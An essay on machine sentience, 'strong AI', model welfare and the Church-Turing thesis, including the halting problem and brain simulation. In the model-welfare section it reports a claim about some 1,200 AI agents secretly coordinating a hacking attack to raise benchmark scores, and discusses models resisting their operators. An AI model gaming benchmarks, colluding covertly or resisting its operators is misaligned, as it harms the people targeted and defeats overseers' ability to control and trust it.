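People mixed up these ideas long before language models. In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. Turing called this the argument from consciousness. The chapter *Philosophical Foundations* distinguishes being aware of one's own mental states, actually feeling emotions, and having beliefs about something in the world. A program that keeps a record of its output "knows" in a limited sense that it wrote a sonnet, but the record isn't evidence that it felt anything while writing.

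Russell and Norvig compare the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether they can swim. English speakers say that airplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers don't need to care which word is used. The comparison works well for "understand", which has no settled meaning for machines, but badly for pain, because what we call a robot's condition doesn't change whether it is in pain.

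### Competence and sentience on a grid

Since competence and sentience are separate, a machine can in principle have any combination of them.

| | Feels nothing | Disputed | Feels something |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow competence** | A chess program | A simulation of a fly's brain | A robot with an insect's feelings |
| **Broad competence** | An AGI that feels nothing | A language-model agent of 2026; a simulated human brain | A human being |

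Almost nobody thinks that a chess program feels anything, however well it plays. A robot that could only clean floors, but felt something like an insect's discomfort when its battery ran low, would be a sentient AI with very little ability. It might not support Searle's strong AI thesis, because its feelings could come from some special chemistry in its circuits and not from its program.

A language-model agent can write, program and plan a trip, so it belongs in the bottom row even though its abilities are uneven. Its column is harder to determine. Companies train these models on human writing, which includes many descriptions of feelings, so a model would probably write convincingly about sadness whether or not it had ever been sad.

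A sufficiently accurate simulation of a human brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would have the abilities of the person it copied. Chalmers would expect it to be conscious, while integrated information theory implies that it would not be if it ran on an ordinary computer, and better performance would not change either conclusion.

Under most definitions, a system can be an AGI without feeling anything. Such a system would be hard to recognize, because a sentient AGI might behave in exactly the same way. Judging whether a particular machine is sentient therefore requires a theory of consciousness as well as test results.

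### Two arguments that change the subject

An argument can look valid only because a term changes its meaning halfway through. Here is one about AGI:

1. The Chinese room shows that strong AI is impossible.
2. AGI is another name for strong AI.
3. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Larson calls AGI strong AI and then presents the Chinese room as a well-known argument against its feasibility. This comes close to arguing that AGI is impossible because Searle refuted strong AI and AGI is strong AI. Even if Searle was right, the first premise is true only of his thesis about minds, and the second is true only if "strong AI" means a broadly capable machine. The argument would also need the premise that no machine can be broadly capable without understanding. The Chinese room does not support that premise, since Searle's argument assumes that a machine could be broadly capable and still understand nothing.

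A similar argument leads to a more exciting conclusion:

1. Strong AI is becoming a reality.
2. A strong AI is a conscious mind.
3. Therefore conscious machines are becoming a reality.

The first premise comes from *Can AI systems have free will?* and the second from Bergmann and Downie. Each is reasonable given its own definition. Neither source draws the conclusion, but a reader who combined a sentence from each might well draw it. The missing premise this time is that broad competence brings consciousness, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

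Both mistakes are easier to see when the term is replaced with its definition. Few people would be persuaded by the argument "The Chinese room shows that no program is sufficient for a mind, so no machine can do most kinds of work."

### Whether to drop "strong AI"

Tyler, in *Against Strong AI*, recommends avoiding the term altogether. He thinks people overheard philosophers arguing about the strong AI hypothesis, took "strong" to describe the machines, and began using it to mean "powerful". He offers no evidence for this history, though the term did shift from describing claims to describing machines. He objects that "strong" is a poor synonym for "smart" and that readers can't tell which meaning a writer intends. He also considers Searle's original concept pointless, because no experiment could distinguish a machine that thinks from one that only acts as though it does.

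The first two objections are good reasons to stop calling machines "strong". "AGI", "conscious AI" and "superintelligence" are clearer, and choosing between them requires a writer to decide what she means.

The third objection is weaker. If no experiment can show whether a machine feels pain, the question will be very hard to answer, but someone deciding whether to switch off the machine's pain signals would still have reason to care. Tyler also misdescribes Searle's case. Searle argued that the strong thesis is false, not that the weak one is safer because it claims less. Philosophers have used his term for the strong thesis for nearly half a century, so dropping it would make the literature harder to follow. "Searle's strong AI" is a little clumsy, but it keeps the useful meaning and prevents the confusion.

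### Anthropic, Microsoft and cruelty to models

Whether an AI has a mind can matter even when nobody doubts its competence, as a dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced that new rules for users would address abusive behavior toward its Claude models from November 12. The policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" (Shanklin, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, 2026). CBS News reports in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) that the company will apply the ban only in extreme cases, when users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose.

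In Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic published in January and uses in training, the company says it isn't sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter for their own sake. It considers the question "live enough to warrant caution", but doesn't claim that Claude can suffer.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had attacked this position three weeks before the new policy. Dastin (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* that Suleyman shares Anthropic's concern with managing AI safely but sees risks in how it trains Claude. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) writes that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". He also describes about 1,200 AI agents that secretly coordinated a hacking attack to improve their benchmark scores, and he fears that such capable systems would be even harder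 to control if they believed they had rights.

One of his arguments is that Anthropic's evidence would be circular. If a company trains a model on text that calls its consciousness uncertain, the model's output will express uncertainty, and that output is not evidence of whether the model is conscious. This is a good argument against relying on models' statements about themselves, but it applies equally to a model trained to deny having feelings.

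His positive argument is that consciousness is "very likely biological", for which he cites Anil Seth. This supports a low probability that Claude is conscious, but doesn't justify the certainty he expresses in his opening lines. He concedes that the science isn't settled, and Seth is more cautious than he is.

Suleyman's argument about control doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. A model could act as though it had been wronged without feeling anything, just as a chess program can act as though it wanted to win. If training a model to regard itself as a possible moral patient makes it resist its operators, that is dangerous even if the model is one. He later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

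The danger he describes comes mainly from the training, though, and a company could forbid pointless cruelty without training its models to think they might be conscious. The ban would barely inconvenience users if Claude feels nothing, and it could prevent some suffering if Claude does. Suleyman has a stronger case against the constitution, because a model that resists its operators could do enormous harm. To evaluate that case, researchers would have to find out whether models trained on such text are harder to control, which they could do without first settling whether the models feel anything.

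## What the Church-Turing thesis says

What a computer could do in principle is a separate question from how much an existing machine such as Claude can do and whether it feels anything. Mathematicians answered much of the first question before anyone had built an electronic computer, while working on a problem in logic that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had made famous in 1928.

### A problem about proof

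If there is someone whom everyone admires, then everyone admires someone. This is true by logic alone, whoever the people are. The reverse is not, because each person might admire someone different. Logicians write such sentences as formulas in a notation called first-order logic, and a formula is provable if it follows from the axioms of logic by fixed rules. Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a rote procedure that would determine whether any given formula was provable. Finding one was the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem", which they considered the main problem of mathematical logic.

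They had some reason for optimism, because a procedure exists for a simpler logic that only joins whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "not". In that logic, a formula containing three basic statements allows eight combinations of true and false, and a clerk can check them all. Hilbert and Ackermann expected that a procedure for the full logic existed too, but the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy did not.

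Someone could prove Hilbert right just by producing a procedure that worked. Proving him wrong was harder, because it meant showing that every possible procedure fails, and nobody had defined precisely what a procedure was.

### Effective methods

Logicians call this kind of procedure an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions:

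1. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
2. It produces the right result in a finite number of steps if the person following it makes no mistakes.
3. A human being could carry it out with only paper and pencil.
4. It requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

Long multiplication meets all four conditions, but a recipe that says "season to taste" does not, because it relies on the cook's judgment. The conditions ignore practical limits. For example, a formula with 60 basic statements has more than a billion billion combinations of true and false. Nobody could check them all, but checking them is still an effective method, because a person with enough time and paper would eventually finish.

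The conditions mention a person because in 1936 a "computer" was a person. Businesses, governments and research establishments employed thousands of people to calculate by rule. Turing still used the word this way in 1947, when he wrote that a planned electronic machine would do the work of about 10,000 computers.

The fourth condition is too vague to use in a proof that no effective method exists. In 1936, Alonzo Church at Princeton and Alan Turing at Cambridge independently published precise substitutes for the whole idea of an effective method.

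### A machine that adds 1

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary machine with an endless paper tape. Each square of the tape is blank or contains one symbol from a finite list. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of states, each like a clerk's place in her instructions. A finite table of rules specifies, for each state and scanned symbol, what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's machines printed digits forever, but the modern version can stop.

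A small Turing machine can add 1 to a binary number, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. The binary number 1011 means one 8, no 4, one 2 and one 1, which add up to 11. To add 1 by hand, you start at the right, change every 1 to 0 until you reach a 0, and change that 0 to 1. The machine needs six rules to do this.

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the end | 0 | 0 | Right | Find the end |
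| Find the end | 1 | 1 | Right | Find the end |
| Find the end | Blank | Blank | Left | Carry |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | Left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | None | Stop |
| Carry | Blank | 1 | None | Stop |

The machine starts in the state "find the end" and scans the leftmost digit of 1011.

| Step | State | Symbol scanned | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Find the end | 1, 0, 1, 1 in turn | 1011 |
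| 5 | Find the end | Blank | 1011 |
| 6 | Carry | 1 (the last digit) | 1010 |
| 7 | Carry | 1 (the third digit) | 1000 |
| 8 | Carry | 0 (the second digit) | 1100 |

The result, 1100, is 12. The last rule is for numbers like 111, where the carry moves past the leftmost digit and the machine writes a new 1 there, giving 1000. These six rules work for a binary number of any length. A clerk could follow them without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers, just as Searle could follow his rules without knowing Chinese.

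### One machine that can do the work of all

The adding machine can only add 1, and a different job needs a different table. But Turing showed that one machine can do the work of any other if its tape contains a description of that machine.

He first turned each table into a string of digits. In his code, the rule "in the second state, on scanning a 1, write 0, move left and stay in the second state" becomes 311322324311. Joining the codes for all the rules, with a 7 between them, gives a whole number that describes the machine.

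The universal machine starts with this description and the other machine's input on its tape. It repeatedly finds the rule for the other machine's current state and symbol, makes the change the rule requires, and records the new state. Its own table never changes, and writing a different description on the tape is enough to make it do a different job.

Modern computers work in much the same way, since they store programs in memory along with data. A laptop differs from a universal Turing machine mainly in having limited memory.

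### The thesis and its converse

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that if a person can calculate the values of a function by an effective method, then some Turing machine can compute that function.

The converse is that if a Turing machine can compute a function, a person can calculate its values by an effective method. This is easy to show, because the machine's table is itself an effective method. For example, anyone who can read the six rules above can carry them out with a pencil.

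The thesis itself is harder to establish, and Turing's answer to Hilbert depends on it. Turing proved mathematically that no Turing machine solves the *Entscheidungsproblem*. To conclude that no effective method solves it, he also had to rule out a method that a clerk could follow but no Turing machine could carry out.

### The evidence

Turing's main argument starts from the limits of a clerk's attention and memory. She can use only a finite number of different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look almost alike. She can take in only a few symbols at once. Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Her attention can move only a limited distance in one step, and any complicated change to the page consists of changes to single symbols. What she does next depends only on the symbols in front of her and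 her state of mind, and Turing argued that she needs only a finite number of states of mind.

Turing then designed a machine with one state for each of the clerk's states of mind. This machine may have to scan several squares at once or jump several squares along the tape, but an ordinary Turing machine can do the same thing one square at a time.

To answer possible doubts that a state of mind is anything like a state of a machine, Turing replaced the clerk's states of mind with written notes. In his argument, the clerk does only one step at a sitting. Before she leaves and forgets the work, she writes a note explaining how to continue. The notes do everything that her states of mind did, and they are just more symbols on paper.

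Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", but Turing's analysis convinced him. Much later, he objected that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its states might have no limit. This is a reasonable doubt about whether Turing's analysis covers everything mathematicians do, but it is a much weaker objection to the thesis, because a clerk whose new ideas affected the result would no longer be following an effective method.

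The tape is another possible weak point. People calculate on two-dimensional sheets, and Turing said only that he thought readers would agree that the second dimension was not essential. His student Robin Gandy complained that he argued this much too briefly. In ordinary cases the missing argument is easy to supply, because a machine can copy a page onto the tape row by row and move back and forth between digits that were adjacent on the page. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, ask how we can be certain that this works for every elaborate arrangement of data. They nevertheless consider Turing's analysis by far the strongest argument for the thesis.

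The agreement of very different definitions is also evidence for the thesis. Church's original definition used the lambda calculus, a process of repeated substitution, and did not mention machines. Another used "recursive" functions, whose equations work out each value from earlier ones. Church, Turing and Kleene proved that these definitions pick out exactly the same functions as Turing machines do, and the same is true of many later definitions and of ordinary programming languages. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the functions had nothing special in common. But the logician Georg Kreisel objected that the agreement does not exclude a systematic error, since all the definitions could be wrong in the same way.

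Finally, nobody has found a function that people can calculate by an effective method but a Turing machine cannot compute. Dershowitz and Gurevich find this argument relatively unconvincing because a similar earlier idea failed. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced what are now called the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before each loop begins. For some time, these seemed to include every function that people could calculate by rule.

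In 1928 Ackermann found an exception. Multiplication is repeated addition, raising to a power is repeated multiplication, and one can go on making new operations in this way. Consider a function that applies the first operation to 1 and 1, the second to 2 and 2, and so on. Its first three values are 1 + 1 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 and 3³ = 27. The fourth is

$$4^{4^{4^{4}}}$$

which has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. A clerk with unlimited paper could calculate every value by rote, but the function grows too fast to be primitive recursive. Ackermann's function was of this kind. A Turing machine can compute it, so it is no threat to the Church-Turing thesis. It does show that a long run of successes can end suddenly, although the thesis has now lasted ninety years and the earlier idea lasted about five.

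### Attempts to prove the thesis

Most logicians accept the thesis but doubt that anyone can prove it. Stephen Kleene, a student of Church's, argued that "effectively calculable" is a vague, intuitive notion, and that no proof can show that it matches an exact one. Turing also thought that all arguments for the thesis were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". He later wrote that propaganda was more appropriate than proof for a closely related claim.

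But vagueness alone can't be decisive. The logician Elliott Mendelson pointed out that the converse of the thesis contains the same vague notion, yet everyone accepts the simple argument for it.

Dershowitz and Gurevich offer a proof of the thesis from four axioms. The axioms say that a calculation goes through a sequence of separate states; that only the structure of each state matters, not what its elements are made of; that a fixed, finite description governs every step; and that the calculation starts with only operations that are undeniably computable. They prove that a Turing machine can compute any numerical function that a method satisfying these axioms can calculate. *Exact Exploration* (2024) strengthens this result by showing that a general kind of abstract machine can imitate such a method step by step without using any operation that the method lacks.

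In 2013, Saul Kripke gave a different argument for the thesis. He treated a calculation as a deduction, in which each result follows logically from the instructions and the earlier results. His argument depends on the assumption that first-order logic can express all such deductions. If it can, it can also prove the results, and a Turing machine can find them by going through every possible proof.

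The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a proof of this kind persuades only people who already accept that its axioms correctly describe effective methods, and that the correctness of the axioms is a new unproved thesis. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) reports the standard reply, that every proof in mathematics starts from axioms that someone could question. Both points are correct, but the axioms still help because a person who doubts the thesis can be asked which axiom a rote calculation could break. That question is much easier to discuss than whether "effective" means "Turing-computable".

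### More functions than programs

Turing machines cannot compute most functions. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can put all programs in a single list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. No list can contain all functions, or even all those that give 0 or 1 for each whole number.

Suppose someone claims to have such a list. The table shows how it might begin.

| Function | Value at 1 | Value at 2 | Value at 3 | Value at 4 |
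|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| New function | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new function reverses the numbers on the diagonal. It differs from the first function at 1, from the second at 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. Since programs fit on a list and functions do not, some functions have no program. Most of these are endless patterns of 0s and 1s that nobody could describe, so few people would care that no program computes them.

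### The halting problem

Programmers do want to know whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. The halting function gives the answer for every program and every input, and no program can compute it. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof, which derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a program H that always gives the right answer. For any program and any input, it prints "yes" if the program would stop on that input and "no" if it would run forever.
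2. Use H to build another program, Q. The input to Q is the text of some program P. Q runs H to find out whether P would stop if its input were its own text. If H prints "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H prints "no", Q stops.
3. Now run Q with its own text as the input. If Q stops, then H must have printed "no", which means that Q runs forever. If Q runs forever, then H must have printed "yes", which means that Q stops.

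Both cases are impossible, so H cannot exist.

The proof shows that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. It does not show that any particular program is beyond understanding. The adding machine, for example, always stops because it reaches the end of the number and then turns back. Running a program and waiting is not enough, since a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day. A tester like H would also settle many mathematical questions with no further thought. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes stops only if there is one, so H could determine whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

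The halting problem also explains why nobody can refute the Church-Turing thesis the way Ackermann refuted its predecessor. Given a list of all primitive recursive functions, a clerk can work out the value of the *n*th function at *n* and add 1, which produces a calculable function that is not on the list. If she tries this with a list of Turing machines, some of them will run forever without producing a value. She would have to skip those machines, but no Turing machine can work out which ones they are.

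Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this proof, although many textbooks credit it to him. The word "halt" does not appear in the paper. Kleene published the argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" first appeared in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing proved instead that no machine can determine whether any given machine will ever print a particular symbol, such as 0. The two problems are nearly the same, because one can alter any program to print a special symbol just before it stops.

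Turing used the printing problem to answer Hilbert. For any machine, he showed how to write a logical formula that is provable if the machine ever prints a 0, and not provable otherwise. A procedure that could tell whether any given formula is provable would therefore solve the printing problem, so no Turing machine can carry out such a procedure. If the thesis is true, no clerk can either. A machine can still confirm that a formula is provable by working through every possible proof until it finds one, but if the formula isn't provable, the search never ends.

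### Three claims that people confuse

The Church-Turing thesis is about what people can calculate by rote. Writers often confuse it with Turing's theorem about the universal machine, or with much stronger claims about every possible machine or all of nature.

| Claim | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Church-Turing thesis: some Turing machine can compute any function that a person can calculate by an effective method | Rote human calculation | Widely accepted, but logicians disagree about whether it can be proved |
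| Universality theorem: one Turing machine can do the work of every Turing machine | Turing machines | Proved in 1936 |
| Physical versions: a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine, or any physical system, can produce | Machines and nature | Open, and dependent on the laws of physics |

The word "universal" makes the theorem sound broader than it is. The universal machine can imitate any *Turing* machine, but the theorem does not cover other devices. The word "mechanical" adds to the confusion, because logicians use it to mean "effective". When a logician writes that Turing machines can carry out any mechanical procedure, she is stating the thesis, but a reader may think she means anything that a machine can do.

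Even experts conflate these claims. In 1980 Allen Newell described the thesis as the claim that there is a most general kind of machine, and cited the agreement between the definitions of Turing, Church and others as support. But those definitions were meant to analyze effective methods, so their agreement provides little evidence about machines that do something no clerk could.

More recently, Peter Shor, who discovered how a quantum computer could factor large numbers, objected that the axioms of Dershowitz and Gurevich do not cover calculations that use chance or quantum effects, and are therefore false in the real world. Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, replies that he and Dershowitz proved the logicians' thesis of the 1930s, which was about calculations in which each step is completely determined. In his view, Shor was thinking of the physical thesis, which is "vastly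 different". Gurevich is right about the history, but Shor's objection would be a good one against anyone who used the same axioms to draw conclusions about all physical devices.

If engineers built a device that solved the halting problem through a physical process that no clerk could imitate with pencil and paper, the physical versions of the Church-Turing thesis would be false. The thesis itself could still be true, and Turing's theorem would certainly still hold.

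## Whether the thesis shows that a computer can simulate a mind

Many people believe that Church and Turing settled whether a computer could reproduce human thought. The usual argument is short:

1. The brain is a physical mechanism.
2. By the Church-Turing thesis, a computer with enough time and memory can do whatever any mechanism does.
3. Therefore a computer can simulate the brain.

Simulating a system means calculating its states or behavior to some stated accuracy, as a weather program calculates tomorrow's temperatures. A computer may well be able to simulate a mind, but the claim that it can simulate any mechanism is not the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote, and some mechanisms, such as a kidney, don't calculate by rote at all. Applying the thesis to the brain would first require showing that a person could in principle work out by rote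 what the brain does, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

The mathematician Richard Elwes makes a careful version of the argument in *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*. He takes the thesis to cover anything computable "by any means whatsoever", and he cites neural networks, logic circuits and quantum computers as evidence, since none of them can compute a function that a Turing machine can't. This is good evidence about systems that people designed or defined in order to compute, but weaker evidence about the brain, which nobody designed and which may not be computing at all.

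### The Church-Turing fallacy

The philosopher Jack Copeland (1998), in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, named this mistake the Church-Turing fallacy. It is the belief that the Church-Turing thesis, or a result that Church or Turing proved, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. One of Copeland's main examples is Searle, who spent decades arguing that programs are not minds. In 1992 Searle wrote that a computer could "demonstrably" simulate the brain's operations, because Church's thesis implied that a computer could simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps.

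Copeland's counterexample is the O-machine, an imaginary device from Turing's 1938 doctoral thesis. It is a Turing machine with an extra part, called an oracle, that correctly answers questions no Turing machine can answer, such as whether any given program will ever stop. Turing did not explain how an oracle would work, and nobody knows how to build one. But an O-machine follows a precise list of steps, one of which is to consult the oracle, so a precise description in steps doesn't guarantee that a Turing machine can carry them out. The example shows that the Church-Turing thesis doesn't rule out an oracle in a person's head, but it isn't evidence that anyone has one.

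In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007), Gualtiero Piccinini traces the mistake to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how to build logical circuits out of simplified neurons that either fire or don't. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), von Neumann concluded that a finite network of such neurons could do anything that "can be completely and unambiguously put into words".

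Von Neumann's conclusion is plausible only for descriptions that specify how to produce the behavior, not just what the behavior should be. The instruction "Print 1 if this program will eventually stop, and 0 if it will run forever" is complete and unambiguous, but no network of this kind can carry it out for every program.

He was more cautious than that sentence suggests. Immediately afterwards, he asked whether the network would be small enough to fit inside the organism and whether anyone could put all of an organism's behavior into words. He thought that anyone could describe each piece of behavior, but he suspected that the simplest description of how we see that two shapes are alike might be a wiring diagram of the visual brain. He doubted whether the full description exists, but his mistake was to assume that a network could do whatever the description specified.

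Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, correctly state Church's thesis as a claim about functions that have a rote procedure. They combine it with Turing's universal machine and conclude that an ordinary computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can compute "any rule-governed input-output function". The halting function is a counterexample, because a definite rule fixes each of its values but no computer can compute it.

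A few lines later, they write that some machine could compute whatever "(presumably effective)" function produces a conscious person's behavior. A computer can compute that function if it is effective, but neither Church nor Turing gave any reason to think that it is. In a 1983 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Churchlands had assumed "with some safety" that what the brain does is computable. That assumption may be safe, but the evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than the Church-Turing thesis.

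The Churchlands and Searle disagreed about the Chinese room, so the fallacy is not limited to one side of that debate. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes how Piccinini found it in an encyclopedia entry published under his own name. He had written that computers can perform any computation if Turing's thesis is correct, and can reproduce mental processes if McCulloch and Pitts were also right that mental processes are computations. Before the entry was published in 2006, someone deleted the condition about McCulloch and Pitts, so the printed version implied that Turing's thesis was enough for computers to reproduce mental processes.

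### A modest physical thesis and a bold one

The obvious way to fix the argument is to replace the Church-Turing thesis with a claim about physical systems. Piccinini distinguishes a modest version of this claim from a bold one.

According to the modest version, any function that a physical machine computes is Turing-computable. This is true only if nobody could ever build a hypercomputer, a machine that computes a function no Turing machine can compute. One imaginary hypercomputer takes a second over its first step, half a second over the next, then a quarter of a second, and so on. Since

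$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\dots=2,$$

it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a program ever stops, it writes a 0, runs the program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. After two seconds, the answer is on the tape.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and other designs need very unusual regions of space and time. Piccinini sees little reason to think that neurons have access to anything of the kind, so he finds the modest thesis plausible for brains. But the thesis covers only systems that compute, and it doesn't establish which systems do. If the brain computes, the modest thesis implies that it isn't a hypercomputer. The brain may instead work without computing, as the stomach does when it digests food.

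The bold version covers every physical system, whether or not it computes, so it applies to the brain. Piccinini objects that this version is false if anything in nature is truly random. For example, if a Geiger counter clicks at random moments, no one could choose a program in advance that was sure to produce the same sequence of clicks.

Continuous quantities are also a problem. Physicists describe a voltage with a real number, which may have infinitely many digits, while a Turing machine works with finite strings of symbols. Some mathematicians have extended the idea of computation to machines that use exact real numbers, but these machines can do more than any Turing machine. For example, there is a real number whose *n*th digit is 1 if the *n*th program stops and 0 if it doesn't. A machine that stored this number exactly could solve the halting problem by looking up the right digit.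 If such machines count as computing, the bold thesis is false. In practice no one could set a voltage to infinitely many digits, so the objection applies to exact simulation but not to approximation.

Piccinini's last objection is that even a true version of the bold thesis would be useless for explaining the mind. It would apply equally to a brain and a bucket of water, whereas computationalism is the hypothesis that computations in the brain explain mental capacities in particular. This is a strong objection to using the thesis as an explanation, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to simulate a brain. Similarly, a meteorologist can simulate the weather with equations that also work for water in a pipe.

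### Gandy's proof and Deutsch's principle

Robin Gandy, Turing's student, separated the claim about clerks from the claim about machines. In 1980 he used the name "Thesis M" for the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. He knew it was false for some imaginary machines, such as ones whose signals can travel at any speed, so he set out to prove it for a more realistic class.

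Gandy's proof covers machines that change in separate steps, without randomness, and satisfy four principles. For example, their parts must have a minimum size and their signals a maximum speed. Unlike Turing's clerk, such a machine can change many parts at once. But how each part changes in a step depends only on the parts near it, so a Turing machine can work out the changes one after another.

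The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the principles exclude some machines that Gandy meant to cover, including a theoretical computer that uses gravity to slow down time. Gandy also excluded analog machines, whose quantities vary continuously. This limitation matters more for the brain because, as the Churchlands point out, a neuron's firing rate varies continuously with the signals it receives. Gandy's proof therefore applies to a step-by-step model of the brain, and to the brain itself only if the model leaves out nothing that matters.

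In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He called this the physical version of the Church-Turing principle. He noted that a Turing machine could not perfectly simulate a system that obeys classical physics, because such a system has a continuous range of states. He suggested a universal quantum computer instead, but did not prove that it could simulate every finite physical system. Stephen Wolfram published a similar thesis the same year.

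A weaker claim, which Copeland and Oron Shagrir call the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy we specify. Allowing approximation removes the difficulty about continuous quantities, since a program can use 3.14159 in place of π, or more digits if necessary. Nobody knows whether this weaker claim is true. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that waves obeying a standard equation could start in a state that a Turing machine can compute and later behave in a way that no Turing machine can compute, though it is unclear whether the starting state is physically possible.

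An even stronger claim is the "Total thesis", that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of a physical system's behavior. Someone might be able to simulate a physical system for as long as she liked without being able to work out everything it would never do, just as a computer can simulate a program without being able to tell whether the program will ever stop.

The evidence for all these theses must come from physics. Church and Turing did not argue for any of them, and their writings do not show whether they would have agreed.

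### Finite minds and stupid parts

Some philosophers have tried to reach the same conclusion from facts about minds. Searle describes a natural argument of this kind, which he does not accept. A person and a computer can follow the same procedure for long division, although only the person is conscious of it, so perhaps many unconscious processes in the brain are also computations. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but psychologists and neuroscientists would have to test it.

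Judson Webb argued in 1980 that a person has only finitely many internal states and can distinguish only finitely many states of her surroundings. In his view, each combination determines her next internal state and what she does, and everything she does is made up of simple actions from a finite stock. If Webb is right, a table could describe her completely. A very simple animal that is either hungry or full, and either sees food or doesn't, needs a table with four lines. A person's table would be unimaginably long, but a program could still contain it. Webb's argument wouldn't need the Church-Turing thesis, because any finite table is Turing-computable.

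The argument therefore depends on whether everything is finite. Piccinini replies that Webb borrowed the assumption of finiteness from Turing's analysis of a clerk, where it has a special justification. A clerk who confused two of her states of mind would make mistakes, so the states must be few enough to tell apart. But a person doesn't have to tell apart the states her brain passes through as she falls asleep, and neuroscientists routinely use equations in which neurons have a continuous range of states. Webb also suggested that physics might allow only finitely many states of the environment, but gave no reason to believe it. His argument for a finite stock of actions was little more than that the first organisms are hard to imagine any other way.

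Piccinini is right that, without scientific evidence, Webb hasn't shown any of this. Finiteness could still turn out to be a fact of physics, which would make Webb's argument much stronger than it was in 1980.

Daniel Dennett argued in 1978 that an explanation of intelligence can't rely on something that is itself intelligent. Suppose a psychologist says we recognize faces because a part of the brain looks at the image and decides who it is. She has only put a little man, or homunculus, inside the head, and now has to explain how he recognizes faces. To avoid this, she must divide the task into simpler tasks until none of them requires any intelligence. Dennett pointed out that the Church-Turing thesis is about tasks of this kind, which "any fool can do". He concluded that if the thesis is true, any psychology that really explains intelligence will describe something a Turing machine can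 do.

Piccinini agrees that psychologists should avoid homunculi, and he accepts Dennett's argument for theories that explain behavior by procedures. But an explanation can describe how parts work together without giving any of them a procedure to follow. For example, a heart valve needs no intelligence or instructions to open when the pressure behind it is high enough.

The weak point in Dennett's argument is the step from "requires no intelligence" to "computable". A radioactive atom has no intelligence, but if its decay is truly random, no program can predict when it will decay. If some parts of the brain behave randomly, a psychologist could explain intelligence without a homunculus, using a theory that no Turing machine could follow exactly.

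### The case from physics and neuroscience

The best case for simulation relies on what scientists know about brains and the laws they obey, and doesn't use the Church-Turing thesis as a premise. It is a case for an approximation good enough to preserve a person's behavior.

Brains are noisy, so they can't depend on very fine detail to work reliably. Von Neumann gave the example of a nerve that signals pressure by how often it fires, perhaps 125 times a second for a high pressure and 71 times for a lower one. If one impulse goes missing, the message hardly changes, whereas a single wrong digit can ruin a written number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the voltage in a neuron varies over a range of 100 millivolts and that the random motion of molecules constantly shifts it by about 0.1 millivolts. A program that recorded the voltage in steps of 0.001 millivolts would make rounding errors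 far smaller than this noise, and it would need only 100,000 different values, which fit into 17 bits.

There may also be a limit to how much detail exists. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued, from the physics of black holes, that a region of space with limited size and energy can have only finitely many distinguishable states. Nobody has tested this limit directly, but if it holds, it is the kind of physical reason for finiteness that Webb lacked.

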